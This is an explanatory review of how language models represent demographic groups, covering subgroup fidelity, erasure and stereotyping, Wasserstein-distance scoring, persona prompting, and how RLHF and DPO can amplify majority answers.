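# Improving demographic representation in language models through post-training and model editing

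## What it means for a language model to represent a group

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them for advice, writing, research and labeling data. These models serve some demographic groups better than others. A demographic group is a set of people who share a trait such as age, gender, race, religion or disability, or a combination of traits. Researchers use "representation" to mean how well a model's output reflects such a group. Many have tried to improve it after the model's initial training, by training the model further or by altering its internals directly.

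*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 211 papers on the subject, repeats an earlier description of representativeness as a "suitcase word", a widely used term with several definitions. Three of its meanings are easy to confuse, and a method that succeeds in one sense can fail in another.

### Three meanings of representation

A model can represent a group by answering as its members would. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) introduced OpinionQA to test this, using Pew opinion-poll questions on topics from abortion to automation and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The gap between the models' views and those of the groups was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Steering the models toward a particular group did not close the gap. People over 65 and widowed people were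 among the worst matched. Subgroup fidelity is how closely a model's answers match a group's when someone asks it to answer as that group. If most members of a group hold a harsh opinion, a faithful model gives that opinion.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail to describe a group fairly. One is erasure, where the group is missing from the model's output, as when a request for a story about "a person" nearly always produces someone from the majority. The other is stereotyping, where the group appears, but only in a few fixed roles. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure more narrowly. It requires a comparison with an alternative output that does less to repeat an unjust social pattern. It also counts an omission only if the output should have reflected the missing information, so a summary that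 doesn't mention someone's nationality is not erasure if the original document never gave it.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) gives an example of such a failure in life-story summaries that three models wrote from interviews. Psychologists rated the summaries, except those from one small model, as more faithful for white people and for women than for others, and the harmful shifts particularly affected Black men. The psychologists also noticed that the models left out painful events. One woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, and her summary did not mention it.

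The last meaning is knowledge, or whether the model has facts about the group's members. *Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) asked three models to list the coauthors of 1,596 scholars from ten disciplines and eight world regions, then checked the lists against bibliographic databases. The share of coauthors the models recovered was about twice as large for highly cited scholars as for less cited ones, though the difference was not significant in clinical medicine. An earlier study by the same team found higher accuracy for Asian and White researchers.

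Fame explains much of this. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three current commercial models on 995 people whose Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed, and the models recognized 93 to 99 percent of them. The remaining gaps therefore probably concern people about whom little has been written. Gender gaps do not always favor men. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) found that models recalled actresses less reliably than actors but female Nobel laureates more reliably than male ones, and the female laureates had far more search results. A large population does not guarantee coverage either. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a catalog of facts drawn from one leading model and found that only three of the world's ten most populous countries were among the catalog's ten most common nationalities.

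These aims can conflict. A model may accurately describe every holiday of a small religion and still portray all its believers as devout old women. The sharper conflict is between matching a group's opinions and removing bias. As Sen and colleagues recount, Lisa Argyle and colleagues argued in 2023 that GPT-3's biases were fine-grained enough to be useful, since they let a well-prompted model reproduce the answers of many kinds of people. If that is right, a method that weakens the model's associations with a group could improve its descriptions of that group while lowering its subgroup fidelity. Critics reply that biased models often omit or distort a group, and that this kind of bias doesn't help them imitate anyone.

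### Who wants better representation

Users have the most obvious interest in representation. Of the papers that Sen and colleagues reviewed, 43 percent concern advice in settings such as medicine, hiring and education. In these settings, a model that lacks background knowledge about a group will give that group's members worse help.

Another 23 percent of the papers concern simulation, in which survey researchers use a model in place of human respondents, mostly because it costs less. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) are wary of replacing people this way, but they allow that simulated answers may be useful in pilot studies or where real participants would have to read distressing material.

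A model can also affect people who never use it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call them indirect stakeholders and give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes. Communities in this position often worry that someone else will speak for them. Wang and colleagues point to autism, where relatives and caretakers have pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma was neglected. A more accurate simulation would not resolve this worry, because researchers could still use it instead of asking the people themselves. Sen and colleagues likewise doubt that technical fixes can meet every objection to simulating subgroups.

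### How developers train a model

A language model is first pretrained on a huge body of text. It predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are adjusted to reduce the prediction error. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. All later training is called post-training.

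The next step is usually fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to produce those answers. Whoever wrote the examples shapes the result, so researchers who want a model to reflect a group can fine-tune it on that group's survey answers or on writing from its communities.

Preference training instead uses people's judgments of which of two or more answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it uses these judgments because qualities such as politeness or tone are hard to capture in a single correct response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.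 Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Post-training takes far less computation than pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, reports figures for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. In the same units of computation, fine-tuning took 4.9, RLHF took 60, and pretraining the underlying GPT-3 took 3,640. Fine-tuning and RLHF together therefore used less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining, though this excludes the cost of paying raters. This makes post-training a practical stage at which to attempt a correction. It also brings in a second set of people, the example writers and raters, whose preferences can shift the model toward some groups and away from others.

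### Editing and steering

In ordinary training, developers choose the examples, and the algorithm determines which weights change. In weight editing, a researcher instead finds a small set of weights that carry a particular fact or association, such as a link between an occupation and a gender, calculates what change to them would alter it, and makes that change while leaving the other weights as they were.

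Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and leaves its weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the method into three steps: the researcher picks a concept, computes a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and adds that direction at chosen layers as the model writes. A common way to get the direction is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Averaging over many such pairs makes the direction more reliable. Because the weights never change, the researcher can restore the original model by no longer adding the direction.

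Steering is attractive because it is reversible, but it has drawbacks. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that the right layer and direction depend on the model's architecture and that disturbing activations can harm fluency or reasoning. One remedy is to steer only on relevant prompts, as in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which uses steering to change facts and a detector to decide when to apply it.

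The two techniques are less distinct than their names suggest. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that a researcher who wants to remove a direction from the activations can compute the equivalent change to the weights once and make it permanently. Either technique may have off-target effects, meaning changes in how the model treats groups, topics or tasks that the intervention was not meant to affect.

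### Why small groups fare badly

Problems with representation begin with who writes the training text. Most pretraining collections draw on Common Crawl, a partial snapshot of the open web that leans heavily toward English. Ziems and colleagues note that an active minority of users produces most web content, and that these users come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Developers then filter the text for quality, and filters that use Wikipedia and similar sources as their standard tend to favor writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

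Filters against harmful content can also remove text about some groups more often than text about others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a widely used blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people, 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender), and 99.3 percent of those mentioning Central Americans. A list of racial and misogynist slurs caught a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions than cisgender ones, so the effect depends on the filter. Two student annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately filled that sample with cases on which the systems disagreed,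 so the figure does not estimate the error rate across the web, but it suggests that much harmless text about these groups never reaches the model.

The text about a group that does make it into training data is often written by outsiders. Web text seldom states its author's identity, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a phrase like "a blind person" is more likely to occur in writing about blind people than in writing by them. Models therefore learn to describe the group as outsiders do. When asked for a blind or partially sighted person's view of immigration, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Pretraining also rewards the most likely continuation, which tends to make a group's members seem more alike than they are.

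Preference training could in principle correct some of this, but few raters belong to small groups. InstructGPT relied on about 40 raters, most of them English speakers. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a random pool of 40 will contain none of its members about two times in three. Larger pools can also be skewed. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to the open dataset OpenAssistant Conversations, but 89.1 percent of its annotators identified as male and their median age was 26, according to Ziems and colleagues.

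Deliberate recruitment helps, but it is difficult. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large multilingual preference dataset, reports that annotators over 55 needed live video help with the software and often finished late or not at all. In India, France and Italy, the team had little or no official ethnicity data for setting recruitment targets. Most public preference datasets cannot be checked for representativeness because, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes, they rarely record detailed demographics.

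How much the makeup of the rater pool matters depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence from raters who hold authority. If a developer wants evidence about which answers do harm, a few well-placed raters may notice what a thousand others miss. If raters decide on the public's behalf, they need to be a fair sample of the public, although a group that makes up 1 percent of the public would then cast only 1 percent of the votes.

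### Which groups are under-examined

Small groups are also scarce in the research meant to detect these problems. Sen and colleagues searched for papers available before December 2024 that ran experiments on text-generating models and considered demographics. Of the 211 they kept, 29 percent concluded that the models were representative, 34 percent that they were partly so, and 32 percent that they were not, while the rest drew no conclusion.

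Findings that language models are representative often rest on limited testing. Of the papers that reached this conclusion, 30 percent gave only an overall result, with no breakdown across several demographic categories or within one, compared with 10 percent of the papers that concluded the opposite. The gap is wider for race. Of the papers that found models racially representative, 47 percent did not specify which racial groups they studied, compared with 9 percent of those that found the opposite.

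Many papers also do not specify whom the models are supposed to represent. In the review, 102 papers name a target population, and another 34 imply the United States by using categories such as "Republican" or "Native American". The other 75 do neither. In all, 88 papers study only the United States.

| Target population | Papers | Share concluding that models are representative |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 75 | 45% |
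| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied | 34 | 14% |
| Other specific populations | 39 | 23% |
| Global | 9 | 11% |

Papers with no stated population are the most optimistic, and it is hard to say about whom.

Only 22 percent of all the studies include any gender beyond male and female. For race, 35 percent go beyond the usual US categories of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, by including Native Americans or Pacific Islanders or by studying populations outside the US. These are the clearest cases of under-examined groups, which studies of language models rarely test. Other groups are under-examined too, but Sen and colleagues looked closely at marginalized groups only within gender and race, and they leave older people and the political fringes to future work.

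Remedies have also received uneven attention. In the review, 64 percent of papers used prompts to measure or steer representation, for example through persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a member of a named group and changes no weights. Only 13 percent used fine-tuning, and Sen and colleagues single out RLHF and model editing as under-examined. Of the fine-tuning papers, 63 percent reached a positive conclusion, compared with 24 percent of those on persona prompting. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the reviewers counted a paper as positive whenever its debiasing method worked, and a model that has stopped repeating a stereotype about a group may be no better at answering as its members would.

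## Measuring how closely a model matches a group

Researchers score subgroup fidelity by comparing two distributions of answers to each survey question. The first is the share of a group's members who chose each answer, usually weighted to correct for who took part in the poll. The second is the share a model gives to each answer when asked to answer as that group. The model's distribution is harder to measure because different ways of eliciting its answers give different results.

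### Getting a distribution out of a model

The most common method uses next-token probabilities. The researcher lists the answer options by letter and ends the prompt where the answer letter should come. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Santurkar and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the answer letters, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. If a model assigns 0.45 to "A" and 0.15 to "B" on a two-option question, the rescaled shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

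Reading the first token's probabilities takes little compute, but chatbots often don't begin their replies with the letter of an answer option. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens with "My answer is". Researchers can supply that opening or allow the model to produce only the listed options. The problem is serious for models trained to follow instructions. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches between these models' first-token probabilities and the answers they then wrote. It warns especially about sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer.

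Researchers can instead ask the model the question many times and count the answers. This costs more, but it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. They can also ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested several methods on a simple case, the flips of a biased coin. Next-token probabilities were badly off, while stated percentages and a written-out string of 30 flips came much closer. The paper calls the difference between what a model can describe and what it produces when sampled the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

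Newer models still show a gap between the distributions they state and the answers they give when sampled. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human answers when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled from them. Models trained specially on behavioral data tended to come closer when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages. A good score with one method therefore doesn't imply a good score with another. A model may correctly report that a group is split 60 to 40 and still give the majority answer every time it is sampled.

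### Wasserstein distance

Most survey questions have ordered answers, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would match the group more closely than one that always answered "not at all". Many standard measures ignore the order and score the two models the same.

Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. Suppose a group's shares on a four-point question are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a model's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The model has 0.3 too little on the first answer, 0.1 too much on the second and 0.2 too much on the third. Moving the excess 0.1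 one step and the excess 0.2 two steps to the first answer makes the distributions match, so the distance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5.

Running totals give the same number. The group's totals after the first, second and third answers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which again sum to 0.5. On a scale with N answers, the largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when one distribution is entirely on the first answer and the other is entirely on the last. Dividing by N − 1 gives the normalized distance, here 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Some papers subtract this from 1 and report the result as a similarity, here 0.83.

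Accuracy on the most common answer is a simpler score, but it discards most of the distribution. The table compares the model above with one that always gives the group's most common answer and one that spreads its answers evenly.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Finds the most common answer | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
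| Model in the example | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No | 0.17 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.27 |
| Even spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No | 0.23 |

The only model that finds the most common answer is also the furthest from the group, because it leaves out the half of the members who disagree. Real models do this too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying the overall majority opinion on OpinionQA questions, but put more than 0.999 of its probability on a single answer in 88 percent of cases. Its average Wasserstein distance from the groups was larger than that of random answers.

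As the even spread in the table suggests, a model can score fairly well on distance without any information about a group if the group's opinions are divided. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that once it corrected for the order of the options, models gave nearly even answers to every question, and they appeared to best match the groups whose answers were most evenly balanced. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without the score of an uninformed guess for comparison. Each score also covers only one group, so even good scores can hide errors in the differences between groups.

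### Why small groups are hard to score

The human shares are estimates too. If half of a group holds a view, the share found in a random sample of n members has a standard error of √(0.25/n). That is about 0.01 with 2,000 respondents and 0.07 with 50, so in the smaller sample a true share of 50 percent could easily be measured as 40 or 60. A general poll of 2,000 people would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, giving a standard error of 0.11.

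This noise makes a model's match to small groups look worse than it is. If a model matches the true shares in the example exactly, its expected normalized distance is about 0.007 from a survey of 2,000 group members but about 0.045 from a survey of 50. Averaging over many questions does not remove the difference, because distances can't be negative, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. One remedy is to measure the distance between two samples of people from the same group and treat it as the best achievable score. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) does this by resampling the human respondents.

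Even a small sample of people can represent a population better than a model does. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes expressing a model's fidelity as the number of real respondents who would be equally informative. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with small samples drawn from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values and beliefs. Samples of 16 people matched the population better than the models did more than 86 percent of the time, and samples of 128 did so 97.6 percent of the time. Even samples drawn from a single demographic subgroup usually came closer to the whole population than the models did. For a small group, asking a couple of dozen members may therefore be the only way to check a model, and their answers may be a better source than the model's.

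### Outsiders' views and flattened groups

Multiple-choice scores can't show whether a model portrays a group as its members do or as outsiders imagine them. To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States for a 2024 study covering 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then prompted four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models) to answer from the perspective of each identity, collected 100 answers per question, and checked whether these were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity so that no result would depend on a single measure.

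One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and measure for a person with impaired vision, 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. The researchers suggest that the result holds for White people because they seldom mention their own race, while outsiders do. On political questions, the result held for non-binary people (32 of 48) and people with impaired vision (27 of 48) but not for White people (15 of 48). The effect disappeared in labeling tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

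The models' answers also varied less than those of people in the groups on almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. On the subject of being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one participant explained that they used both he/him and they/them.

Wang and colleagues tested two partial remedies. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre worked better, and usually moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote. But a name does not show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so this remedy can't be used for two of the groups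 the models portrayed worst.

Their remaining objection would stand even if the models became more accurate. Prompting by identity assumes that identity is what makes a person's answer different, which can make differences between groups seem innate and fixed. For instance, GPT-4 opened some of its answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and as a White man with "Hey, friend!" The researchers found identity prompts unnecessary when the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, because prompts built on other details, such as pets and favorite meals, produced at least as wide a range.

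### Replies, and what newer models show

Some researchers accept these findings but attribute them to prompts that give only a demographic label. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the problems are tractable if prompts contain detailed information about individuals. They cite an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave a model each person's transcript. The model predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did, and the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups narrowed. This approach largely answers the criticism that models treat members of a group as interchangeable, but it requires researchers to find and interview those members first, which is the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

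People are also poor judges of groups they don't belong to. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), men and women made larger errors when they predicted the other gender's judgments, especially when women predicted men's. An open OpenAI model's errors were fairly similar for both genders. If no member of a group is available, a model may do better than a person from outside it. However, the study covered only men and women, and many people write about both, so the result may not hold for groups that people write about less.

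In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about fixed identities. They divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three socioeconomic groups and simulated each person with a small Llama model. The real groups overlapped almost completely, but the simulated ones formed visible clusters. The researchers then gave three models the recorded life events of 100 respondents to a British panel survey and trained a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each person. Compared with a demographic profile alone, this cut the shortfall in variety within groups by between a quarter and somewhat more than a third. Random life events without this training achieved roughly 35 to 46 percent of that improvement, so part of the gain came from adding any details at all, whether or not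 they were true of the person.

Flattening persists in newer and larger models. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol the profiles of real American survey respondents. Within each party, simulated answers varied less than real ones in every test, and party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it does among people. GPT-6.1-Sol showed the strongest flattening, with less than half the human spread. Unlike the other models, it answered all the questions in one go, which may account for some of the difference.

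Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, backstories and instructions to avoid the party line mostly made simulated people inconsistent, which is a poor substitute for real variety. On Qwen, simulated people given the selected versions of these methods were only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as real people who answered the same survey twice, ten days apart. Giving each simulated person their own lasting disagreements with their party worked better, but the simulated public still differed from a human sample more than two human samples differ from each other.

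A simulation that understates the variation within a group can mislead even when its averages are right. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) examined how much more readily Democrats suspect Republicans than their own party of undermining democracy. One simulation method produced a gap of 0.460, close to the 0.445 found in people. But its simulated Democrats agreed with one another more than real Democrats do, so the standardized effect was 3.6 instead of 1.9.

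A model can flatten a group without caricaturing it. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), eight models used fewer answer options than people did, but they answered moral questions much the same way whatever the persona's politics, which explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in answers. The finding that models resemble outsiders imitating a group still rests on models from 2023, because these newer tests do not repeat the comparison with human imitators. Wang and colleagues also limited their claim to models trained on ordinary web text, and left open whether human feedback or text labeled with its authors' identities would help.

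### Persona prompting as the baseline

Persona prompting needs no training, so it is the baseline that any training method has to beat. Its performance depends heavily on the wording. Suh and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA with different prompts for the same group. When the prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.138. When it told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, the distance was 0.209, worse than the 0.178 for an even spread. Comparing a training method only with the second prompt would credit the method with an improvement that rewording the prompt achieves without training.

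Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of prompt on five open models. Presenting the group through a short interview lowered the distance on OpinionQA for their best model, OLMo-2-7B, from about 0.14 to 0.12. Interviews and surnames also reduced stereotyped language when the models wrote self-descriptions. Across all the prompts, self-descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most formulaic. OpinionQA has no separate answers for non-binary or Middle Eastern people, so the researchers could not measure how closely the models matched these groups' answers.

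The largest test of whom persona prompting helps is *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). The study had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt, and compared their ratings with those of 971 human annotators of known gender, age, race and education. Without a profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 models trained to follow instructions, the match improved for five, stayed the same for two and worsened for five.

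The averages for instruction-trained models combined opposite effects. Profiles brought these models closer to White annotators and to men, and moved them away from women and from Black and Asian annotators. Profiles also improved the match with people who had finished only high school and worsened it with those who had graduate degrees, so the split was not simply between majority and minority groups. Similarity fell most for Black women on offensiveness, by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point rating, that is like moving about a third of the probability one step further from the group's answers.

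The errors seem to arise partly because the models have learned to raise their offensiveness ratings when almost any group is mentioned. Black annotators rated texts as more offensive than average by 0.052, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a Black profile raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' politeness ratings had started too low, so a similar increase brought them closer to people's ratings, often without reproducing what was distinctive about the group named. The study dropped categories with too few annotators and kept only men and women, so its results don't extend to non-binary people. Each text had about six ratings in total, which makes the comparison for any one text very noisy, but the main pattern held up in checks for this.

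Which groups benefit from prompting also depends on the task. On OpinionQA, Lutz and colleagues found the smallest distances for Black personas and the largest for White ones. They did not compare these with answers given without a persona, so their result does not show that prompting itself helped Black respondents more.

A harder test is whether a prompted model can predict people's answers better than their demographics alone can. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared two Claude and two Llama models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On US social attitudes, the best model only tied with the table at predicting individuals' answers. On values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest baseline. The models also relied far too much on identity. A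 person's politics explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. A lookup table can't predict answers to questions that no survey has included, and a trained model could be most useful for those.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the European Social Survey to separate the effects of different parts of a persona prompt. The study simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 countries on 42 questions, using two small open models. For each question, Wang measured the correlation between the real and simulated country averages. For one model, the median correlation was −0.03 when the prompt gave only age and gender, and 0.52 when it also named the country. Longer profiles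 did not consistently raise it further. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals was at most 0.03 in the study's four main tests, while a simple statistical model with five demographic variables reached 0.21. Using the average of neighboring countries as the estimate for each country ranked the countries about as well as the language model did, and it estimated their actual averages much more accurately.

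Some of the errors came from misreading the answer scale rather than from what the model knew about a country. The model ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, and on ten of these a higher number meant less of the thing the question asked about. The prompts had given the scale only as a range of numbers. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, giving the model the country's name helped about as much on these questions as on the others. The median correlation within countries also rose, but only to 0.08. A model trained on survey answers could likewise improve by learning which way the scales run, without learning more about the people who answered.

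## How ordinary preference training changes whom a model represents

Most chatbots that researchers prompt to answer as a demographic group have already gone through preference training. Developers use this training to make a chatbot helpful and harmless, and they rarely intend it to change which groups its answers resemble. The training can still do so, partly because of how it combines many people's judgments into one score.

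### From raters' choices to a trained model

RLHF turns raters' choices between answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The formula gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The predicted split among raters depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly, and if r₁ is 2 higher than r₂, 88 percent prefer answer 1. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers answer 1: r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)). Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights until the raters' recorded choices are as likely as possible under the formula.

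The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who rated the answer. When two groups of raters disagree, it fits a single reward to both groups' ratings, as if every rater were equally unsure.

The language model then trains to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the fine-tuned model it started as. Write π(y) for the probability the model now gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. Training maximizes the average of

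r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight of this KL penalty. In the best possible solution, the expression has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would raise the average. Setting the two values equal gives

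π(1) / π(2) = (π_ref(1) / π_ref(2)) × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β).

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that grows very quickly as β shrinks.

### What happens to a minority's answer

Suppose that 90 percent of raters choose answer 1 with probability 0.8, and the other 10 percent choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the reward gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' 73/27 split. If β is 0.1, the odds of answer 1 become exp(9.95), or about 21,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives the answer the minority prefers.

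The table repeats the calculation for other mixes of the same two kinds of rater.

| Raters who lean toward answer 2 | Pooled rate for answer 1 | Reward gap | Answer 2's share, β = 1 | Answer 2's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.99 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 41% | 3% |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.08 | 48% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.20 | 55% | 88% |

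With the weaker penalty, including the 10 percent makes no practical difference, because answer 2 disappears either way. They would need to make up about 43 percent of the pool to bring the two answers level. A small group loses representation only on questions where it disagrees with the majority.

Even a β of 1 preserves the raters' split only if the reference model favors neither answer. If the reference model gave answer 1 nine times in ten, the odds of answer 1 after training would be 9 × 2.7, or about 24 to 1, and answer 2 would fall to 4 percent. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes this distortion to the KL penalty, calls the extreme case "preference collapse", and proposes a different penalty meant to make the model match the raters' preferences.

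In real training, developers usually stop well before the best possible solution, and a chatbot can produce countless long answers rather than just the two in the example. The formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but does not predict how far a particular model will move.

DPO pushes toward the same solution. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, as r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + c, where c is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so c cancels out. DPO therefore needs no reward model, and instead adjusts the language model until the formula makes the raters' choices as likely as possible. In the example, the best fit still has to predict a preference rate of 0.73, which requires β times the change in log odds to equal 0.99. With β at 0.1, that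 again means 21,000 to 1. In practice, the two methods can produce different models, because only RLHF trains on new answers that the model writes during training.

### A controlled test

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether training exaggerates a majority whose size the experimenters control. They selected OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of two large groups differ, with groups defined by party, education or religion. These included 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They reworded some of the selected questions to build 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

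They then trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B in five ways: fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, by group relative policy optimization, or by both in either order. Group relative policy optimization is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question, and the "group" in its name refers to those answers.

All five training methods made the models agree with the majority more often than its share of the training examples would predict. On questions not covered in training, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the training data. Fine-tuning alone was among the methods that amplified the majority most, although it uses no reward or KL penalty, so the mathematics of RLHF can't fully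 explain the amplification.

The formula does help explain a second experiment, in which the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B partisan leanings of different strengths and then tried to remove them. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to the middle. DPO on a balanced set barely moved the models, and removing the strongest leanings took a clear majority of examples from the other party. Under the formula, balanced preferences produce a reward gap of zero, which leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. A developer who recruits a perfectly balanced pool of raters may therefore preserve whatever leaning the model already has.

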